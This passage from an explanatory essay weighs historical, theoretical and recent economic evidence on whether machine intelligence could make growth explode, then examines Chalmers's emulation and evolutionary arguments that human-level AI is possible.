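Roodman does not expect infinite output either. He reads the infinity as a sign that something the equation leaves out will start to matter. New ideas take time to spread, for example, and the energy reaching the Earth is limited. When he took a related model with several inputs and added natural resources that economic activity uses up, output shot up and then collapsed to zero. So he thinks the long record shows that the human economy is unstable and might spike or plunge. He names AI as the most plausible cause of a new explosion, but nothing in the data points to machines. Like Hanson, he bases that choice on what he knows about technology.

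### Whether the early data show acceleration

The researcher Ben Garfinkel disputed the evidence for the curve in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He accepted that growth had increased greatly in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but doubted that this continued an older trend. Growth may instead have been slow and roughly steady for thousands of years, sped up once over a few centuries, and then settled at a new rate.

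Telling these stories apart requires knowing whether growth was already accelerating before about 1500, and the figures for that period are very poor. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he fitted the growth equation to population estimates up to 1700, B came out between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data are consistent with ordinary exponential growth. He also thought that archaeological studies that estimate population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains were at least weakly in tension with the accelerating curve, but he put the chance that they were almost useless for this question at about one in three.

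Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the comments. He agreed that the population data from AD 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use, and his own example shows how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If population grew fivefold from AD 1 to 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have grown about 13,000-fold before AD 1. With about 200 million people alive in AD 1, that leaves only about 15,000 in the world in 10,000 BC, which is far too few, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth and a starting population of about 2 million. That is quite plausible, so the example would no longer be evidence of acceleration.

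Christiano nevertheless thought the accelerating curve was more likely to be right. A model with three separate growth rates and two transitions has more adjustable parameters, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong, and any particular version of it should start with a lower probability. He also argued that three steady rates fit the period after 1500 very badly. He said people take the model seriously only because of a folk belief in two great revolutions, which rests on the same sort of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population data.

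Garfinkel did not think simplicity should count for so much. Farming societies differed from industrial ones in their energy sources, transport, education, institutions and use of organised research, and he found it easy to believe that such differences raised the growth rate. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel offered one such explanation, from the economic historian Robert Allen. Trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines eventually made research profitable. Garfinkel also said that a transition lasting several centuries would produce rising growth after 1500 anyway, so the better modern data cannot be used to settle which view is right.

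Roodman objected that much of Garfinkel's critique tested whether growth rises in proportion to size, which means a B of 1. A B of 0.55 also leads to infinity, so Roodman argued that the important question is whether B is above zero. Garfinkel agreed. This weakens Garfinkel's case where he had only ruled out a B of 1, but the early data remain inconclusive because his range for B, −0.2 to 0.5, includes both steady growth and a curve that reaches infinity.

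Roodman also conceded that it was quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all of these episodes are in the past.

I'm inclined to say neither side won on the data, because there is so little of it. They differ mostly on how far to trust a simple formula when the evidence is thin. Christiano said that historical extrapolation left him at "maybe, maybe not" on a takeoff soon, but it was enough to stop him assuming that the future would resemble the recent past. Mainly, it led him to look at what was happening in technology.

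### Productivity that grows by equal steps

More recent data are much better, and they are evidence against an accelerating curve. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studies total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It finds that productivity tends to grow by a constant amount, rather than by a constant percentage as economists usually assume.

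If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it is estimated to have risen by about 0.025 a year since then. That was growth of 2.5% a year at first, but only 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity had doubled, and 1% after 60 years. Economists have long puzzled over why productivity growth slowed down. On this account there was no slowdown to explain, because productivity kept rising by about the same amount each year.

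When both models were fitted to data from 1947 to 1983 and used to predict 1984 to 2019, the constant-percentage model predicted far too much growth, while the constant-amount model stayed close to the actual path. Forecast comparisons over a longer American series, from 1890 to 2022, put almost all the weight of evidence on constant amounts, even starting from a strong presumption against them. Across 23 countries, the constant-percentage model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60% larger. Asian economies such as Taiwan showed no sustained acceleration either, even during their years of "miracle" growth.

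When productivity grows by constant amounts, its percentage growth rate halves each time productivity doubles, which corresponds to a B of −1 in the equation for the accelerating curve. If the American trend continues, productivity will be growing by about 0.7% a year in 2047, when Roodman's median path becomes infinite. Total output can grow faster, since people also accumulate capital and the number of workers may rise. But neither would make growth accelerate for long without a contribution from productivity or population.

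Jones and colleagues compared growth by constant amounts with growth by constant percentages but did not test an accelerating curve, and 130 years of data cannot show what happened over ten thousand years. Their straight line also fails when extended far enough, since carrying it back from 1947 gives zero productivity in 1907.

The line must therefore have changed slope at some point, and the paper finds that it did. The yearly increase in American productivity began to grow around 1930, as several new technologies came into wide use, and by 1950 it was more than three times as large. Neither model predicted this. Machines that could do research might cause another such change, but a forecaster with only the productivity figures could not know when it would come or how large it would be.

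## What growth theory predicts if machines can do research

Economists can study the proposed mechanism behind accelerating growth without fitting a curve to past data. The relevant question is how that mechanism would work if machines could do research.

### The ideas feedback loop

In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, and more ideas support more people. This loop speeds up because ideas raise output beyond what the extra workers add. If a country doubles its workers and factories, it can duplicate everything it makes, so output doubles. If it also has better designs, output more than doubles.

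Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving dates the break in the loop to about 1880, when birth rates in rich countries began to fall. Extra output in those countries then made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population. Income per person in the richest economies has since grown by about 2% a year without speeding up, much as the theory predicts.

Some evidence for the loop does not depend on estimates of past growth rates. Kremer compared five regions that had almost no contact with each other for thousands of years. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BC exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. Two rankings of five regions would match by chance only 1 time in 120. But the more populous regions were also larger and may have had better crops and animals, so population may not have been the cause.

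A rival explanation for the break is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. If so, adding machine researchers might not restart the acceleration. Davidson checked several growth models and found that growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to respond to output, even with ideas getting harder to find as fast as they did. In the same models, falling birth rates would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had stayed much easier to find. He concluded that birth rates were probably the main cause, though he thought it reasonable to remain unsure.

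### The equation for ideas

The standard equation says how quickly researchers add to the stock of ideas:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ determines whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, c·R^λ·A^(φ−1). If research effort stays fixed, this rate rises over time when φ is above 1, stays constant when φ is 1, and falls when φ is below 1. Economists who have measured φ nearly always find that it is below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

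When φ is below 1, technology grows at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. Technology then grows at λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of research effort. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, values based on the Bloom study, research effort has to grow by 3% a year for technology to grow by 1% a year. For each doubling of technology to take the same time as the last, research effort has to be eight times as large.

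Rich countries have managed this by increasing their number of researchers exponentially, which they cannot do forever if their populations stop growing. The theory therefore predicts that growth will slow during this century unless something other than people can do research. Davidson gave about 75% probability to this account of recent growth. He considered stagnation highly plausible and explosive growth plausible.

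### Why theory favours acceleration

Steady growth is hard to derive from theory. In most models that try to explain where technology comes from, growth stays constant only if some parameter has one exact value, such as a φ of 1 with a fixed number of researchers. A slightly higher value makes growth explode, and a slightly lower one makes it fade. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Solow avoided the problem by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside his model.

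Roodman writes in the abstract of his 2026 paper that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. His plain-language account for Open Philanthropy gives the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows from 2 units to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36. One more generation would take each input from 6 to 42 and output to 1,764.

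The example requires labour to grow with output, but labour no longer does. So the example describes the present economy only if something else can replace population growth.

At least one model, by the economist Pietro Peretto, produces steady growth without requiring a parameter to have an exact value. It assumes that new firms appear whenever research becomes more rewarding, and that they spread research spending more thinly. Davidson took the model seriously but found some of its implications hard to believe. For example, the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, but many markets have become more concentrated.

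### Machines as workers

Suppose a machine can do the work of one person. It costs $50,000 to build and produces $50,000 of output a year, and its owners spend half of that output on more machines. A million machines produce $50 billion a year, and half of that buys another 500,000 machines, so the stock grows by 50% a year. It doubles in about 20 months and grows nearly 58-fold in a decade.

No human workforce can grow like that, but the result depends heavily on the cost of the machines and the share of output reinvested. The annual growth rate is the share of output reinvested times annual output per dollar of machines, minus the share of machines that wear out each year. If each machine produces its own cost in a year, owners reinvest 20% of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year, growth falls to 15%. If each machine instead costs two and a half years of its own output, roughly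 the ratio of capital to output in the American economy, growth is only 3%.

So far, the growth rate is constant, but it rises once the machines also do research, because better technology lets each machine produce more or makes machines cheaper to build. If output per machine doubles in the original example, the stock of machines grows by 100% a year instead of 50%.

Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how much of production relies on things the economy cannot make more of, such as human labour or land. Suppose output rises by 1%, and investment in machines and research rises with it. The stock of machines eventually grows by 1% too, which adds 0.4% to output if machines account for 40% of production. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, the extra research eventually raises technology, and so output, by a third of a percent. The total is about 0.73%, less than the original 1%, so the feedback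 weakens with each round. But if machines take over people's work and account for 90% of production, the total is about 1.23%, and each round of growth is larger than the one before.

On these numbers, growth starts to accelerate once machines account for more than two thirds of production. If they account for all of it, growth accelerates no matter how hard ideas are to find, as long as research achieves something. This is the core of the theoretical argument, and it doesn't depend on a long-run growth curve.

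### Bottlenecks

The calculation above assumes that machines can replace scarce inputs fairly easily, but a hospital with unlimited diagnostic software still needs nurses. A bottleneck is an input or task that stays scarce and limits total output, however abundant everything else becomes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can make up for another, and when σ is below 1, every task is essential.

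Suppose people continue to do tasks that account for a tenth of all costs, and machines do the rest. If σ is one half, output Y is given by

1/Y = 0.9/M + 0.1/H

M is the amount of work done on the automated tasks and H is the amount done on the human ones. Both start at 1, so output does too. As M grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and output approaches 10. Output can exceed 10 only if people do more of the remaining work or get better at it.

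The table shows how many times output rises as machines do more of the automated work, for three values of σ.

| Increase in automated work | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.6 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| 100-fold | 2.7 | 9.2 | 39 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.7 | 9.9 | 146 |
| Unlimited | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The ceiling depends strongly on σ. It limits the level of output, but not how fast the economy gets there. A tenfold rise is enough for almost nine years of 30% annual growth. The ceiling would also be higher if people who lost their jobs moved into the remaining ones. If they increased human work there tenfold, output could rise a hundredfold.

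The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out much of this logic in a paper first published in 2017. In their model, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth temporarily, and growth stays higher only if automation keeps spreading. Growth can explode if machines take over all the tasks in both production and research.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea to the American economy. They use a σ of 0.3, which makes bottlenecks severe. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 2%. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

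Charles Jones (2026) uses computers as a historical example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop machine now has about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks whether anyone in 1970 who knew this increase was coming would have predicted that American growth would stay at about 2%.

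That is a good reason not to infer explosive growth from cheap computing, but it is weaker evidence about machines that can do nearly everything people do. People still had to decide which problems computers should solve and what to do with the answers. The theoretical argument assumes that machines can make those decisions too.

Bottlenecks may also limit the dangers of machine intelligence less than its benefits. Jones points out that damaging one weak link can break a chain, so someone could do great harm with a machine that was superhuman only at software engineering. A small effect on GDP would therefore not show that people can safely ignore machine intelligence.

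### Forecasts from 2021 to 2026

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He got this lower bound by multiplying the probability that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time (more than 30%) by the probability that it would then cause explosive growth (more than one third). His actual estimate of the overall probability was about 30%, according to the outline of his appendices in the Coefficient Giving report. These figures are judgements from 2021 about technology as well as economics, and do not follow from the equations.

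Economists at the time expected much slower growth. In the survey Davidson cites, the average forecast for growth in world output per person until 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. But the survey gave them figures only for the twentieth century and included no questions about advanced AI.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an explosion in American data up to 2014. He ran seven tests on figures such as productivity, wages and the share of income going to owners of capital. Five tests gave evidence against an explosion. The other two gave evidence for one, but the trends were so slow that it would arrive around 2100. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 as a result, but not his probability for the second half of the century.

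Capital's share of income, one of Nordhaus's indicators, has since risen. Jones and Tonetti put it at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. An approaching growth explosion would require a rising share, but the rise has other possible causes, such as firms facing less competition.

Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers nine objections, including regulation and scarce physical inputs. It finds that none decisively rules out growth about ten times faster than today's, but considers high confidence in such growth unwarranted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls both reports useful as thought experiments but limited in method.

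Newer models quantify the loop, and their results differ widely. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people remain essential for some tasks.

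Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives the figure for 2040 in the fast scenario as 13%, but he expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen earlier.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate a much faster explosion. Machines do all research on AI software and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Their model combines two feedback loops, in which progress in one field of research helps other fields and higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation spreads fast enough.

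The two papers make different forecasts, but in both, growth depends mainly on how soon machines take over the tasks that would otherwise limit it. Jones and Tonetti estimate the pace of automation mainly from seventy years of experience with tractors, machine tools and computers, while Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to recent progress in AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the disagreement largely to bottlenecks. Someone who expects machines to take over almost every task within twenty years has no reason to accept a forecast based on the historical pace, but growth theory cannot show that this expectation is right.

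Cunningham and colleagues used a general index of AI capability to calculate whether the loop within AI research is already strong enough to sustain itself. They found that this would require each one-point rise in the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and this figure has been rising. Progress in AI could accelerate without much effect on GDP if systems became very good at improving algorithms but not at other work.

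### Slow adoption

Economists who study how AI will affect existing jobs over the next decade make much smaller forecasts. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over by the likely savings on that work. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate implies a productivity gain of under 1%, and Aghion and Bunel's implies about 7%.

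Both estimates concern cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, so neither tests the ideas loop. The sevenfold gap between them shows how much even a ten-year forecast depends on assumptions about which tasks AI can do and how much it lowers their cost.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will take decades even if the technology improves quickly, because firms have to develop products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators at a human pace. Electric motors raised factory productivity only after owners redesigned their buildings around them, which took about forty years. Davidson had considered a similar argument from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who found that the economic effects of a new technology can lag decades behind its best examples. Brynjolfsson was more optimistic, concluding that weak productivity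 figures do not show that a technology will disappoint.

The electric motor may be a poor guide to machines that can do whole jobs. Firms would need to reorganise less around a machine that learned its work as a new employee does. The whole economy also does not need to change at once. Cunningham and colleagues note that an AI company can use its own revenue to buy more chips and data, so part of the economic loop can operate within a single firm. Davidson argued that the incentive to remove obstacles would be huge, and that it might be enough for one country to remove them.

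These replies work better for AI research than for the whole economy. A laboratory can start using a new model the day training ends, but hospitals, building sites and courts cannot change as quickly. Cunningham and colleagues themselves expect that politics and regulation could slow change substantially, even after machines can do research as well and as cheaply as people. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that output will explode soon after the first human-level machine, but a weaker reason to doubt that machine intelligence could advance very fast.

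### What current growth figures show

Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026) that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The government had revised the figure up because of consumer spending and business investment, including in AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which put productivity growth at the low end of its range over the past two years.

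The growth figure is not evidence that machines have started to replace human labour on a large scale. Building a data centre, like building a railway, adds to GDP during construction, whether or not the computers inside ever do anything useful. Growth in a single quarter is also noisy, and consumer spending contributed to this figure.

Productivity is more relevant, and its growth looks ordinary so far. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, income per person starts out growing by 4.2% a year. Output per hour rose by 2.1%, which is much closer to the starting rate of about 2% in their slow scenario. This suggests that the whole economy is not yet automating as fast as the computer industry.

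But an explosion could look like this in its early years. Suppose machine workers start by producing a thousandth of the economy's output, and their output grows by 50% a year, as in the example above. After five years, they would produce less than 1% of the economy's initial output and add about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, which would be too little to distinguish from normal ups and downs. After ten years, they would add nearly three points.

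### Numbers that still come from economic data

The theoretical argument doesn't depend on Roodman's fitted curve or Hanson's growth modes, but most of its numbers come from economic data. The table lists the main ones in Jones and Tonetti's model.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How much past discoveries affect new ones (φ) | −2 | Bloom and colleagues' work on research and productivity |
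| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.3 | Judgement informed by economic estimates |
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 or 9.5 percentage points a year | American business, or the computer industry |
| How fast people improve at their tasks | 0.5% a year | Introspection, consistent with past growth |
| Share of output invested in equipment | 20% | Earlier economic research |
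| Share of tasks that machines never take over | 3% or none | Chosen to illustrate the possibilities |

Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past, a step they call "heroic". They also combine several of the numbers into a measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself. Growth explodes if this measure is above 1, and it is 0.95 for American business and 2.06 for the computer industry. A small error in the business figures could therefore turn their slow scenario into one that eventually explodes, although the explosion might still take a very long time.

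Models of AI research replace some of these numbers with data about AI. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, explains that the usual method compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. This avoids using GDP, but it still assumes that a past relationship will hold. Predicting how faster AI research would affect economic growth also requires estimating how much AI is worth to the rest of the economy. *GATE* (2025) tries to model the whole chain from computing to output, but it leaves out some scarce resources and acknowledges that they could substantially change the timing and extent of automation.

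Whether growth would accelerate depends on these numbers only if something remains scarce. If machines could do every task and build more of themselves without running short of land, energy or materials, growth would accelerate for any realistic values. If people remain essential for even a few tasks, the numbers largely determine whether output doubles, rises tenfold or rises a thousandfold.

Economic data can't show what share of tasks machines will never take over. Jones and Tonetti simulated three futures. In the first, 3% of tasks stay human forever; in the second, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it; and in the third, machines eventually do every task. In their simulations with data for American business, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. Choosing between them depends on what machines will be able to do, which growth theory assumes rather than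 predicts.

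## Whether machines can match human intelligence

The reasons for thinking that machines could do most of what people do come from biology and computer science, and they require no data on economic output.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out two of the main arguments premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010). Both conclude that there will be AI before long, absent defeaters. By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research, or a general lack of interest in it.

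Chalmers defined defeaters narrowly because his conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that prevented AI counted as one. A lack of ability doesn't count. If engineers worked on the problem for a thousand years and never solved it, he would be wrong, but if governments banned the research and the ban held, his conclusion would stand. His claim is therefore about what people will be able to build, while a forecast also has to allow for wars and bans. Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it by about 2040.

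### The emulation argument

Whole brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Chalmers's argument from emulation has three premises: the human brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate that machine before long, and an emulation of it would be AI.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and nothing in biology suggests that the brain is an exception. The claim that a brain emulation would be AI is close to true by definition, since an emulation roughly reproduces human behaviour and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that people will be able to emulate a brain. He supports this claim by arguing that a computer can in principle simulate physical processes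 to any desired accuracy, and that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to understand how intelligence works. Engineers could copy a brain part by part, much as someone can copy out a book in a language they can't read. But whether they could do this within centuries, and not just in principle, depends on progress in microscopes and recording methods, which no philosophical argument can settle.

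Some philosophers who argue that machines cannot be intelligent deny that a machine could behave as people do. Others, including John Searle and Ned Block, deny only that it would understand what it was doing. In Searle's best-known example, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions written in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concludes that running a program is not the same as understanding, but he grants that the answers could be good. Chalmers disagrees with Searle and Block about the mind, but he doesn't need to settle that dispute here, because a machine intelligence revolution requires only that machines can do things like design useful drugs, whether or not they understand them.

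J. R. Lucas, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus deny that an ordinary computer could produce all intelligent human behaviour. Lucas appealed to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. He argued that people can see the truth of a statement that a given machine cannot prove. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and Dreyfus argued that human thought does not consist of following explicit rules. Chalmers answers that the machine need not be a conventional computer. If brains exploit special quantum processes, engineers could build devices that exploit them too, and if thought happens below the level of explicit rules, artificial neural networks might reproduce it.

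Later developments support the answer to Dreyfus, because today's leading AI systems are neural networks. The answer to Penrose shows only that AI remains possible. If Penrose is right, engineers will first need physics that nobody has yet discovered, and the claim that AI will arrive "before long" loses much of its support.

The remaining view is that something non-physical steers the brain and engineers could neither copy nor create it. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, sees little evidence for this stronger view, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

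### Where brain emulation stands

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the first detailed roadmap for brain emulation in 2008. Its successor is *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). According to its executive summary, emulating a brain requires recording its activity, reconstructing its wiring and building a digital model from the results.

Work on brain emulation has progressed most in reconstructing the brain's wiring. Since 2008, scientists have mapped the first entire insect brains. They have also built various prototype models. But no one has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this lack of data the main obstacle, ahead of computer hardware and algorithms. If they are right, cheaper computing will do little to bring emulation closer.

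A wiring diagram is not enough to simulate a brain. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Yet Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, acknowledges that sceptics can still complain that there is no convincing digital worm. The map shows which cells touch, but not how strongly one cell affects another or how that changes as the animal learns. Earlier projects on larger brains also disappointed. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 with the goal of simulating a rodent brain, and the European Union later put roughly €1 billion into the related Human Brain Project. Both produced useful tools and data, but several of the original goals proved harder than expected.

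Zanichelli and colleagues think it is increasingly plausible to faithfully emulate the brains of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, bees and small fish. They think this might be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human about a million times as many.

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust for mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse. Taking the images would cost $200–300 million and require 20 electron microscopes for about five years. People would then have to check the software's tracing of each neuron, which would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. At that price, checking the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $9–26 trillion. Nobody will pay this, so human emulation depends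 on software that can do nearly all the checking. AI is already improving at this kind of work, so machine intelligence may come first and make emulation feasible.

The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, reports that scientists now think human brain emulation will eventually happen, and that it is probably a few decades away. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, so a large increase in funding could speed up progress considerably. The prospect of emulation remains a good reason to think that human-level machines are possible, though it gives almost no reason to expect them soon.

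### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight before aeroplanes, when birds, bats and insects had already shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

Engineers have advantages over natural selection in producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that engineers can test directly for the abilities they want, whereas evolution was not aimed at intelligence. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it often worked against larger brains because they use energy and take a long time to mature. Engineers can also run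 computers on grid electricity, while evolution had to produce the chemistry that powers a cell.

Engineers could use these advantages to rerun evolution inside a computer. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this would work, because a brute-force simulation is infeasible and nobody knows how much computing power cleverer methods could save. They find more promise in the general argument that if evolution could produce intelligence without extraordinary luck, the problem is probably not extremely difficult for engineers either.

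Even this version of the evolutionary argument requires some independent confidence in engineers, because they might be bad at the kind of search that evolution does well. Someone who was confident enough that engineers could solve extremely hard problems would not need the argument.

The more serious difficulty is the phrase "without extraordinary luck". Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who wonders how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for someone to make an observation also determine what that person will see. The fact that humans evolved therefore seems to be almost no evidence about how hard it was.

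Its strength as evidence depends on an unresolved dispute about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and don't know its number.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the people who exist. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then learn you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people would be after tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities in which more people exist. Tails then starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and learning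 you are in one of the first ten rooms makes the two equally likely.

Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption gives enormous support to the view that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains vastly more observers. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that this support would outweigh even evidence that made the opposite view a trillion trillion times as probable. Many people will take this as a reason to distrust the assumption, since it settles a biological question with hardly any biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, if the relevant group is all evolved intelligent beings, the fact that humans evolved favours neither view, and one has to look at the details of how they evolved.

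The selection effect guarantees that intelligence and everything it requires evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of it evolved elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to reach her food without any training. Elephants are comparable to the non-human great apes in several respects. This convergent evolution is strong evidence that a fairly clever animal can evolve from one with a simple nervous system without extraordinary luck.

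This evidence doesn't show how hard it is to evolve a nervous system, or to get from animal intelligence to human intelligence. All these animals inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, and nervous systems like ours may have been very hard to evolve. Crows and octopuses may also have brains that work well at their current level but could never scale up to human-level thought. Nothing else on Earth has independently reached the human level, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to get there is likely to take over the niche and may wipe out its rivals, as humans seem to have done with other hominids.

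The timing of evolution provides further evidence, some of it unfavourable. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that human intelligence took around 4 billion years to appear on a planet that may stay habitable for only another billion or so. There is no obvious reason why intelligence should typically take about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it typically took much less time, we would probably have found ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that it typically takes much longer than a star lasts, and that most planets like Earth never produce it.

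But the same reasoning limits the number of very unlikely steps. Suppose that intelligence requires n such steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all by time t is then proportional to tⁿ. Humans arrived about four fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, and the share of planets with intelligent life that would produce it this early is 0.8ⁿ. This is 51% for three steps, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty. So there were probably only a few hard steps, although any one of them could have been almost impossibly hard.

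The timing of those steps matters more for AI than their difficulty. On planets where intelligence evolves, hard steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available time, however hard each one is. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only about 6 million years ago, little more than a thousandth of the time evolution took, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since. Convergent evolution makes hard steps unlikely between the first nervous systems and clever animals. Many of the best remaining candidates, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, came earlier, and engineers don't have to repeat them.

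A weaker form of the evolutionary argument still holds. The argument cannot rule out that intelligence was hard to evolve, but most of the difficulty may well lie in parts of biology that a computer designer can skip.

### More than one route

In the second chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes five routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement of people, direct links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. He argues that having several routes makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's reasoning, gives two main reasons to treat superintelligence this century as a serious possibility. One is that there are several routes to it, and the other is that intelligent systems could help improve themselves.

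Having several possible routes to human-level machine intelligence helps less if they would fail for the same reasons. Suppose two methods each have an even chance of working by some date. The chance that at least one works is 75% if their prospects are independent, but only 50% if both depend entirely on the same unknown fact.

Emulation and ordinary AI research are fairly independent technically. Emulation requires excellent data about brains but no theory of intelligence, while AI research requires a way to design or train an intelligent system but no brain scans. Chalmers divided AI research into writing a program by hand, machine learning and artificial evolution. He doubted that programming by hand would succeed but did not rule out the others. If all these methods failed, an explanation would be needed for why brains can do something that no other arrangement of matter can be made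 to do.

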